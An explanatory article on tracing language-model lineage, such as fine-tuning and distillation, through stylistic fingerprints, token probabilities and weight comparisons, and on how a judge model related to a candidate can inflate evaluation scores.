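# Tracing model lineage through stylistic fingerprints, and what it means for evaluation validity

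## How language models become related, and where evaluations depend on other models

A language model's lineage consists of the model its developers started from, its earlier versions, and any other models whose output they used to train it. Lineage matters for evaluation because language models now do much of the grading, and a grader may be related to the model it grades. Developers often don't document lineage, so researchers have tried to infer it from the text that models write, using stylistic fingerprints. These are regularities of wording, syntax, layout or token choice that distinguish one model's output from another's. They are unintentional, unlike watermarks, which are detectable signals that developers build into a model's output.

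### Tokens and log-likelihood

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. An evaluator can also use the model to score a text from another source, by feeding the text in and recording the probability the model gave to each token that came next.

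Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer has three tokens, "It", "is", "Paris". A model gives a probability of 0.1 to "It" as the first token, 0.8 to "is" after "It", and 0.9 to "Paris" after "It is". The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.072. Products over hundreds of tokens become unmanageably small, so researchers add logarithms instead, which here gives −2.30 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −2.63. This sum is the log-likelihood of the answer under that model, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer. Longer texts add more negative terms, so comparisons usually use the average per token, here −0.88.

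Suppose a second model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 and agrees with the first model on everything else. Its log-likelihood for the same answer is −1.02, or −0.34 per token. Both models give "Paris" the same probability, so the log-likelihoods differ only because the models differ in how likely they are to open with a full sentence. Log-likelihood can therefore reflect style as well as knowledge, but a high value proves little by itself, since bland text scores well under almost any model.

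### How models become related

Language models are most directly related when one inherits another's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a published base model further, so the new model starts with everything its parent had learned. Developers can also merge several parents by averaging their parameters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models that developers share online, counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, not just its design or code. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of a single published model, Qwen2.5-7B, most of them made by fine-tuning, merging or both.

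Successive versions from one developer are also related, but more loosely. A new release may continue from the old weights or be trained from scratch with much the same design and data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as members of one family if they share a design and have overlapping training data, and gives the versions and sizes of GPT as an example. It distinguishes this from inheritance, where a developer builds one model directly on another, and from the case where the two models are the same. Its definition of inheritance covers both fine-tuning a model and training another on its outputs, which are quite different operations.

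Training on another model's outputs is distillation, and it passes on behaviour without passing on weights. A developer sends questions to a teacher, collects the answers and fine-tunes a student on the resulting pairs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the quantity that this training drives down:

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i,\, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

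Here $q_i$ is a question, $r_i^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer to it, and $P_S$ is the probability that the student assigns to that token given the question and the earlier tokens. The expression is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answers under the student, so distillation in this form raises the student's log-likelihood for the teacher's text. It weights every token equally, including "It" as well as "Paris". If a teacher habitually opens with "It is", distillation will raise the student's probability for that opening from 0.1 towards 0.5, whether or not anyone wanted the student to pick up the habit.

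This method needs only questions and answers, and *KDFP* (2026) notes that it is the only option when the teacher is proprietary. With access to the teacher's internals, a developer can also train the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. Two well-known early students, Alpaca and Vicuna, were made by question-and-answer distillation from OpenAI's GPT models. The teacher needn't be stronger than the student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) observes that industrial developers increasingly use weaker as well as stronger teachers, from earlier generations or other model families.

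*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents one case unusually well. The researchers assembled about 800,000 samples, averaging some 5,400 tokens each. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning samples. To produce these, they drew several attempts per problem from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. They also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or had long paragraphs, and asked for a thinking style with short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no markdown. They then fine-tuned six smaller models on the collection, four from the Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The correctness filter was meant to transfer reasoning ability, but the same samples also contained much of DeepSeek's house style. Each of the six models therefore has two lines of descent, one through its original weights and one through its teacher.

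Models can also become related by accident. The same DeepSeek researchers write that they trained the underlying base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. They accept that the base model may have learned from other models indirectly.

That exposure has become harder to avoid. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for detector errors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The figure counts pages, and developers filter web crawls before training, so it doesn't measure the proportion of model-written text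 in training data. Still, a model with no trace of other models in its training is increasingly unlikely, so evaluators should expect faint resemblance between two recent models by default.

### Why lineage often goes undisclosed

Some developers simply neglect to document their models' parentage. Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models, listed 3,265,679 of them on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). The site has a field for naming a model's base, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models there have no documented parentage, though some of those will have no parent.

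Other developers have reasons not to disclose distillation. It lets a competitor acquire expensive capabilities cheaply, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says it raises concerns about unfair advantage and policy violations, at a time when major providers repeatedly report it on an industrial scale. For pairs of models that were probably unrelated, the researchers chose models from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between them. A developer that had trained on a rival's answers anyway would invite a dispute by announcing it.

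A company may not disclose a model's parent at launch, even when the parent is openly available. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reported that the announcement left out the model's base, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that the connection emerged when a developer came across the model's identifier. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the base after users pressed it, and that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from Kimi. Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. A student of a proprietary teacher has no such identifier, because it contains none of the teacher's weights or files, so its text may be the only evidence an outsider has.

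### Where a model can enter an evaluation

An evaluation needs questions, a judge to assess the answers of the candidate (the model under evaluation), and usually a standard for a good answer. Language models can supply all three. A model that writes the questions chooses their topics and wording, and may choose tasks that models related to it have been trained on. If a model writes the reference answers, a candidate with similar tendencies may appear closer to the standard than an equally correct candidate without them. A model that acts as the judge, scoring or comparing answers, has the most direct influence.

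People use judges because they are cheap and agree with humans fairly well. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites an early and influential test in which GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time. The same paper lists the known failings of judges that compare two answers: they are sensitive to answer order, reward length, and favour text they generated themselves.

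Judging takes a few main forms.

- In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers to one question and picks the better. One prompt reproduced in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lets the judge return A, B or a tie, with ties reserved for answers that are truly indistinguishable.
- With a numeric score the judge sees a single answer and rates it. The scale varies: that paper also uses 0 to 100, while the sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together.
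- A yes-or-no rubric breaks the standard into separate criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Some rubrics award partial points instead.

Any of these can include a reference answer. DeepSeek used a prompt of this kind while building the 800,000 samples. The prompt gave DeepSeek-V3 a question, a reference answer and a new answer, and asked it to return "correct" or "incorrect". These judgments helped determine which samples went into training, so a judge can affect a model's lineage as well as its score.

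A judge's taste can affect some of these forms of judging more than others. When two answers are both correct, a pairwise judge must still choose one, and style is often the only basis left for choosing. Style has much less influence when the judge checks a specific criterion, such as "names Paris as the capital".

### One student, one related judge

Suppose a company trains student model S on the answers of teacher model T and doesn't disclose it. A benchmark compares S with a rival on 100 questions. The judge, J, is another model from T's family, and it picks S's answer 58 times.

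Perhaps S is simply better because T taught it to answer well. But J may also be responding to T's habits of phrasing and layout, which S picked up in training. In that case, the relationship between S and J has inflated the score, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. An evaluator looking at the 58 would want to know whether anyone can detect this relationship if the company doesn't disclose it, how much it adds to the score beyond what S's answers deserve, and whether a different judge, a different test, or an adjustment to the numbers would correct for it.

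A second judge doesn't fully settle the matter. Suppose a judge unrelated to S compares the same answers and prefers S only 51 times. That judge has its own preferences, and it could be related to the rival without anyone knowing. A gap of seven on 100 questions can also easily arise by chance.

This arrangement is common. Li and colleagues found that three widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, all used GPT-4 as the judge, and that the candidates included models trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. DeepSeek-R1 is a less clear case. Its developers reported 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and its base model's training data included an unknown quantity of OpenAI-written answers from the web. Nobody has shown whether this affected the score. Human voters on the public site Chatbot Arena also put R1 joint first in January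 2025, in a ranking that adjusts for style, which suggests that much of its success reflects the quality of its answers.

Detecting the kinship between S and J means identifying an ancestor of S, which is a different task from identifying who wrote a text. If S produced an unsigned answer, its author is S, not T. A text normally has one author, but that author may have many ancestors. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the six students above, descends from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct through its weights, from DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 through its training samples, and possibly from some OpenAI models through the web pages that DeepSeek's base model was trained on.

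An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how easily the two tasks can be confused. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, one teacher per copy, and then trained a small text classifier to tell the three students' answers apart. The classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the three teachers were asked to recognise their own students' output, their accuracies were between 29.8% and 53.2%, no better than guessing. So the teachers' data had changed the students' writing in ways that a purpose-built classifier could detect. But each student had a different teacher, so identifying the student also identified the teacher, and the classifier had learned from labelled examples of every student's writing. An evaluator who meets S for the first time has plenty of text by S and by T, but no examples labelled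 "written by a student of T". Rawat and colleagues found that identifying the teacher from the student alone is very hard, but becomes feasible with a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the student used as a baseline.

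## Recognising a model or its family from what it writes

Researchers usually recognise a model's writing with a trained classifier, like the one Li and colleagues used to tell three student models apart. They send the same prompts to several models, convert each answer into a list of measurements, and train the classifier on answers from known models. Then they test it on answers to prompts that weren't used in training. If answers to the same prompt appeared in both training and testing, the classifier could succeed by memorising what a particular model wrote in response to that prompt, and researchers would learn little from its accuracy about how that model writes in general.

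*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that, on full chat answers, the classifiers in Sun and colleagues' *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) identified which of five models had written the text 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That figure alone doesn't show which writing habits distinguished the models, or whether those habits would remain after editing.

### Which habits identify a model

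Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, compared several kinds of evidence on the same texts. They put 799 prompts to 19 models from eight families, and for their main test took one model per family, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. A guess would be right 12.5% of the time. Their main classifier was logistic regression, which learns a weight for every feature and every model, adds up the weighted features of a new answer, and picks the model with the highest total. They tried four kinds of feature:

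- Layout features are 25 counts of things like headings, bullet points, sentences, commas and repeated phrases. They register that a model likes to answer in lists.
- Grammar and vocabulary features include the share of function words such as "the" and "of", the variety of the vocabulary, and short sequences of parts of speech.
- Wording features are individual words, pairs of words, and strings of three to five characters. A term counts for more if it is frequent in one answer and rare across the others, so a pair like "worth noting" can mark out a model that overuses it.
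- Embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for a whole text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings.

Modarres and colleagues then stripped the texts of formatting, punctuation and capitalisation, along with up to 15 words at either end, where stock openings and closings tend to be. Separately, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each answer, and finally they stripped the paraphrases too. The table gives the percentage of answers that the classifier matched to the right model.

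| Features | Original | Stripped | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52.4 | 25.6 | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 60.7 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 41.8 |
| Wording | 80.1 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 53.9 |
| Embeddings | 66.0 | 50.9 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| All four together | 81.4 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 55.9 |

Wording is the best single clue in every column. Layout is weaker, and stripping halves its accuracy. Paraphrasing hardly affects layout's accuracy, partly because GPT-4o-mini was told to keep the paragraphs, lists and approximate length. A freer rewrite would probably lower it more. Embeddings evidently capture a good deal of style as well as meaning, since stripping lowers their accuracy by 15 points but leaves most of the meaning intact.

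Even after both treatments, the classifier gets 56% with all the features, more than four times the rate for guessing. So light editing is a poor way to hide which model wrote a text, provided there is plenty of text. When long answers had been paraphrased and stripped, accuracy fell from roughly 50% on the full answers to about 27% on 50 words from the end and about 22% on 50 words from the beginning or middle.

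The task matters at least as much as the editing. When Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on a prompt collection it hadn't trained on, it identified which model wrote 95% of unedited answers that argued a case or gave advice, and 88% of creative pieces. It identified only 36% when the task was to rewrite a supplied passage and 39% when it was to combine supplied notes. The source material determines most of the words in these tasks, so the model has few choices to make. Some models are still recognisable. The classifier identified all of Claude Haiku 4.5's note-combining answers, but only 15% of DeepSeek V4's. An evaluator who wants to fingerprint a model would therefore do better to collect fresh answers to open-ended prompts than to reuse its answers from a benchmark with strict formats.

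Fingerprints also exist in other languages, but they transfer poorly between languages. Classifiers trained and tested on a single language were 86% accurate for Persian and 84% for Chinese, slightly better than for English. When Modarres and colleagues trained on one of the three languages and tested on another, average accuracy fell to 33%, though they had to leave out the wording features, which don't carry over between scripts.

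### Telling close relatives apart

Models in the same family differ less in style, but how much less varies widely, and some relatives still write quite differently. Modarres and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of relatives, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using all the features, the classifiers were 61% accurate for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, 79% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% for two releases of Mistral Small that are the same size.

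To study smaller differences under control, they fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then varied the add-on's strength in steps from zero to full. Using wording features, the classifier correctly distinguished the adapted versions from the original about 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over all the strengths. Its accuracy between neighbouring strengths was 52% for Llama and 57% for Qwen. A small amount of further training can therefore leave a trace, but successive versions of one model may be practically indistinguishable.

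The same team also compared three distilled students with their teachers. The classifier told a Llama student from its teacher 75% of the time, a Gemma student 78%, and a Mistral student almost always. The experiment didn't test whether each student resembled its teacher more than it resembled an unrelated model, so these results aren't evidence for or against kinship. Two related models can be easy to tell apart and still write more like each other than like unrelated models. The results do show that an evaluator can't assume a student will write enough like its teacher for a classifier that recognises the teacher to flag the student too.

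Another practical obstacle is that these classifiers choose from a fixed list, so they will attribute a ninth model's text to one of the eight. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model needs some way to compare it with models outside that list.

### Naming the developer from a single text

Large models have now read so much text by other models that they can do some of this without a list or special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers, using 25 prompts for each kind of text. They showed the texts one at a time to five recent models acting as detectors, and asked each to name the developer, model family and version and list the features of the text that supported its answer. The detectors had no web access and no examples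 to compare against.

Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better and Gemini 4 Argon about the same. Some strong models did much worse. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 59% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 29%, and both mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic whatever they read. On texts from the other eight developers, Fable 5.2 did best, naming the right developer 35% of the time, compared with 20% for Opus 5.5 and 12% for Argon.

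Opus 5.5 was worse at identifying exact versions. It named the right version for about half the texts from the three oldest models, and for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. It typically named an older model from the same developer instead, which suggests that a house style persists from one release to the next. Opus 5.5 could even match the two models released after it, Sol and Argon, to the right developer.

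The detectors largely agreed on what those house styles are. According to their explanations, GPT models hedge, point out gaps in the evidence rather than inventing details, and often use aphorisms. Claude models have a dry wit, treat opposing views charitably and end quietly. Gemini models pile up adjectives and stock phrases, and put invented sources and quotations in their news articles. There were punctuation habits too, such as spaces around dashes for Claude and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks for Gemini. An editor can remove these in seconds, but several of the other habits concern what the text does and would take substantial rewriting to remove. The story prompts came from StoryScope (Russell and colleagues, 2026). By Desai and colleagues' account, StoryScope found that AI-written stories generally state their themes and morals more openly than human ones, which swapping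 a few words wouldn't change either.

The detectors' errors are the most suggestive result for lineage. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly identified Moonshot as the source of 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by K2.6, the two releases before K3. The detectors attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT.

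Desai and colleagues call these errors consistent with reported distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude. A US government advisory says that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5, and Elon Musk testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI models. But this consistency is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Alibaba and MiniMax are accused of copying both Claude and GPT, so attributing their models to either would have counted as consistent.

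Another possible explanation is that detectors name a famous model when they don't recognise the real one. Desai and colleagues tested for this by looking at the reasons the detectors gave. For most of the open-weight models' texts that were attributed to Claude, the detectors cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude, so these attributions look like fallback guesses. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, though they found far fewer of Claude's traits in those texts than in K3's. A misattribution rate around 90% can therefore occur with or without much resemblance, so by itself it is weak evidence of lineage.

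Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 look different. All three detectors reported Claude's dry wit in their texts, Opus 5.5 also noticed endings that return to the opening, and Argon noticed the spaced dashes. If the detectors were inventing reasons after settling on Claude, they should have done so for Kimi K2 as well. The researchers also found the same shifts in a conventional style analysis, even after removing the dense style that recent models share. So it is fairly likely that K3 and GLM-5.3 write more like Claude than their predecessors did. Distillation would explain that, and so might a large amount of Claude's writing in their other training data.

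### Finding relatives through one-word answers

Most of the methods so far identify an author, and provide evidence about families only through their mistakes. Another approach is to measure how similar models are and check whether the most similar ones are related. Bruckner does this with very little text. He asks each model ten questions that allow only a one-word answer, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour, a random animal or the result of a coin flip. He asks each question in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, generally 30 times per language.

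Asking a model for a random number once reveals almost nothing about which model it is, but the distribution of its answers over repeated requests is distinctive, because language models are bad at being random. In English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far each of them is from their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

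$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose model A always answers 42, and model B answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half. The average distribution gives 42 a probability of 0.75 and 37 a probability of 0.25. For A, the sum is $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$. For B, it is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 0.208$. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, 0.311. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common, such as those of A and a model that always answers 47. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, or 0.558 for A and B. Bruckner averages the divergence, not the distance, over all the questions.

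He measured 165 models this way, for about $34 in total. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. He then assigned each of the 163 models with at least one relative in the collection to the family of its nearest neighbour, the model with the lowest divergence from it. This gave the right family for 59.5% of them, compared with 18.4% expected by chance, taking into account that some families are much bigger than others.

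Results varied widely between families. The method identified 83% of GLM models and assigned no other models to that family. It identified 90% of GPT models, but only 58% of Claude models and 55% of Gemini models. It identified 73% of Qwen models, but half of the models it assigned to Qwen were not Qwen models.

Sorting the whole collection into families failed almost completely. Bruckner built a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar models and groups, then cut it into 19 groups, one for each family label. The result scored 0.023 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means the groups match the families exactly and about 0 means they match no better than random groups would. His more convincing explanation is that a model's closest neighbour is often a relative, while the family as a whole is scattered. The method can therefore suggest where to look for one model's relatives, but it can't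 produce a family tree. He also points out that several labels cover a single model and that one, "other", is a mixture of 17 unrelated models, but 17 models out of 165 can't account for much of the failure.

A model's nearest neighbour can point to its origin. Cogito v2.1, whose developer documents that it started from a DeepSeek base, came out closest to three DeepSeek models. Palmyra X5, which its vendor, Writer, markets as its own model, had a divergence of only 0.141 from a Qwen3 model, about what Bruckner found between two halves of one model's answers. He presents this as a statistical match and makes no accusation. But the method can miss a known parent. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B descends from Llama 3.3, yet it came out closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy training after the base model was finished.

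The method requires only the ability to send a few hundred short questions and read the replies. The model must answer without reasoning first, and Bruckner excluded those that won't. Results also depend on which company hosts the model. For models that several companies serve, the median divergence between two hosts' copies was 0.227, and 10 of the 34 pairs of copies he compared were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Evaluators should therefore query each model through its own developer where possible, to avoid mistaking a difference in hosting for a difference in lineage.

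### Comparing the likeliest next words

A model's probabilities contain more information than its answers, since they also show what else it might have written. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded each model's 20 most probable next tokens. To compare two models on a sentence, they divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number of distinct tokens in at least one of the lists. If one model's top three were "Paris", "the" and "a", and another's were "Paris", "the" and "located", the similarity would be two out of four, or 0.5. The two models' overall similarity is the average over the 250 sentences.

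TokenPrint reports an AUC of 0.859 for separating related models from other models. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pair of models from the same lineage group has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair from different groups, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An AUC of 0.859 means that the pair from different groups looks more alike about one time in seven.

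That figure comes from the model's internal state shortly before the end of its computation. Outsiders can read that state only if the weights are public. The final output works better, with an AUC of 0.90, and the five most likely tokens alone give 0.87. An API that returned those five tokens would be enough, but many commercial APIs return only text.

A high similarity can have more than one cause. Wu and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.48 between models in the Pythia series, which trained on identical data but don't share weights. The average was 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their base models, and 0.22 between models with no documented relationship. The first two averages each come from only three pairs, and most of the gap between them disappears after a correction for shared vocabulary. Still, training on the same data evidently makes models look about as alike as direct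 descent does. The effect extended to models from other organisations that had trained on the same collection of text as Pythia, including one with a quite different architecture.

The test most relevant to distillation used five of the student models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. For each student, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 other models by their similarity to it. The student's original base ranked first once and second the other four times. The model ranked above it was usually a close relative of the base, such as its chat version.

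The Llama student is the most informative case. Its two nearest neighbours were both Llama models, even though all four Qwen-based students in the collection had learned from the same teacher as it had. Its fingerprint reflected its inherited weights more than its teacher. One student is weak evidence, but it suggests a problem for the earlier case of student S, judge J and teacher T. If S started from a base outside T's family, a test like this may well identify the base and miss T, the source of J's possible bias.

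### Checking the weights themselves

When both models' weights are public, an evaluator can compare the weights directly instead of the text. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare the matrices in the models' attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For each layer they calculate singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. Fine-tuning mostly changes the small singular values, so the large ones stay close to the original model's.

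Someone trying to disguise a copied model could reorder or rescale its matrices in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged. To resist this, Wang and colleagues multiply certain matrices together before comparing models, since the changes cancel out in the product. They also match up layers between models of different depths, in case someone has removed or added some. On 55 pairs of models, their better version reached an F1 score of 0.987 at its best threshold. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and heavily pruned ones. F1 is an average of the share of flagged pairs that are related and the share of related pairs that are flagged.

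This is stronger evidence of inheritance than any text-based method provides, and it needs no prompts. But it can't be used on a proprietary model, and it can't reveal distillation because it detects only inherited weights.

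## Naming a student's teacher from its text alone

An evaluator who suspects distillation often has only the student's answers as evidence. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether those answers are enough to name the teacher. Their students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each fine-tuned on answers from one of five teachers: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were summarising (news, biomedical papers and film reviews), answering multiple-choice questions with reasoning, and following general instructions. They then tried to pick the right teacher from the five, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

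### Why the obvious tests fail

The simplest way to identify a student's teacher is to compare their answers, which should be more alike than the student's and any other model's. Wadhwa and colleagues measured similarity with word counts and with BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words that have similar meanings in context, but neither worked. On science questions, the student of Llama 3 8B had a word-count similarity of 0.54 to its real teacher and 0.56 to Llama 3 70B. On news summaries, word-count similarity was higher for the real teacher, at 0.71 to 0.60, but BERTScore was marginally higher for the 70B model. A classifier given only similarity scores had an average AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The subject matter probably explains much of this, because any two models that summarise the same article will use the same names and most of the same nouns, regardless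 of their teachers.

Another method is to pick the teacher that gives the student's text the lowest perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of minus the average log-likelihood per token. The answer that scored −0.88 per token in the earlier example has a perplexity of 2.4, and a score of −0.34 corresponds to 1.4. A teacher should give its own student's text a low perplexity, but Gemma gave much higher perplexity to the film summaries written by its own student. Wadhwa and colleagues don't explain why. My best reading is that teachers differ in how they score all text, and that these differences outweigh the small advantage a student's text gets from its own teacher, since GPT-2 makes mistakes that any stronger model would consider improbable.

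### Part-of-speech templates

Wadhwa and colleagues had more success when they ignored the words and looked at grammar. A program called a tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and a template is a short sequence of these labels. Here are two invented sentences with their tags:

| Tag | DT | NN | VBZ | DT | JJ | NN | IN | JJ | NNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | The | film | is | a | sharp | satire | of | modern | politics |
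| Second sentence | The | plot | offers | a | clever | twist | on | familiar | themes |

DT is a determiner, NN a singular noun, VBZ a present-tense verb, JJ an adjective, IN a preposition and NNS a plural noun. Sliding a four-tag window along either sentence gives six templates:

- DT NN VBZ DT
- NN VBZ DT JJ
- VBZ DT JJ NN
- DT JJ NN IN
- JJ NN IN JJ
- NN IN JJ NNS

The sentences share only the words "the" and "a", so comparing word counts would show little similarity, but their templates are identical. A model that habitually uses these templates will produce them whatever the topic.

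The researchers collected the 50 most common four-tag templates in the teachers' texts and recorded which of them each text contained. They trained a logistic regression on the teachers' texts, labelled by author, then applied it to the students' texts and took the predicted author as the student's teacher. As noted earlier, an evaluator who meets a new student has no examples labelled "written by a student of T". This method needs only examples by T, provided that T's habits survive in the student.

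The table gives the percentage of student texts for which the classifier identified the right teacher, using either templates or sequences of one to four words.

| Task | Word sequences | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN-DailyMail) | 58 | 60 |
| Biomedical summaries (PubMed) | 68 | 71 |
| Film review summaries (Rotten Tomatoes) | 44 | 54 |
| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 56 | 69 |
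| Science questions (OpenbookQA) | 48 | 51 |
| Questions about physical relationships (QuaRel) | 50 | 59 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 56 | 55 |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. The figures in the body text are different (for example, 68% instead of 71% for templates on PubMed) and match an appendix test that used 50 examples rather than 1,000.

Templates do best on six of the seven tasks, but they lead by only two or three points on three of those six. Word sequences score well above chance on all seven, so wording carries evidence about the teacher. Plain similarity measures miss this evidence because they count every word, while a trained classifier can learn which words distinguish the teachers and ignore the rest.

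Accuracy of 50% to 70% on single texts could be enough, since an evaluator can collect hundreds of answers from one student and take the classifier's most common prediction. This only works if the errors are spread across different teachers. If the classifier consistently mistakes one teacher's students for another's, more text will make the wrong answer look more certain.

The experiment was also an easy case because each student had only one teacher, that teacher was always among the candidates, and the student had no further training afterwards. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the practical implications of their accuracies "a bit unclear".

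### Modern students with further training

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried templates on a harder and more realistic case in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They took two of the Qwen-based students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and twelve models that other groups had made by training those students further. Most of the twelve were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and saw no more of R1's text. There were ten candidate teachers.

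The template classifier named R1 for nine of the twelve on mathematics prompts but for only one on conversational prompts. It also missed R1 for both of the original students on the conversational prompts, so further training didn't cause the errors. Two language models that compared the texts directly got 11 or 12 correct on mathematics and at most one on conversation. These errors are consistent, so extra text can't fix them.

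Jang and colleagues' own method, SCOUT, named R1 for all twelve on both kinds of prompt. It also starts from tag sequences, three to five tags long, in the first 2,000 characters of each answer. It averages each candidate's counts over all the prompts to make a profile, and discards the 15% of sequences whose rates vary least between candidates. Then it measures the distance from each student answer to each profile and corrects for the fact that some candidates are close to everybody:

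$$Z_k=\frac{d_k-m_k}{s_k}$$

Here $d_k$ is the average distance between the student's answers and the profile of candidate $k$. $m_k$ is the average distance between the other candidates' answers and that profile, and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of those distances. The method names the candidate with the lowest score as the teacher.

Suppose a student is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B. The other candidates are on average 0.42 from A, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.60 from B, with a spread of 0.10. Subtracting the average from the student's distance and dividing by the spread gives scores of −0.4 for A and −1.5 for B. SCOUT names B as the teacher, even though A is nearer, because the other candidates are about as close to A as the student is, but much farther from B.

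Without this correction, the same profiles gave R1 as the teacher for all twelve models on mathematics, but for only two models on the first set of conversational prompts and one on the second.

The twelve successes behind the perfect score are far from independent, though, because all the models descend from the same teacher through just two students. The conversational result also depends on how many sequences SCOUT discards. When it discarded 10% or 15%, it was right for all twelve models on both conversational sets, but when it discarded none, it was right for only one model on one set and three on the other. In separate experiments on students that Jang and colleagues trained, 10% and 15% again worked best, which is some evidence that the setting isn't peculiar to R1.

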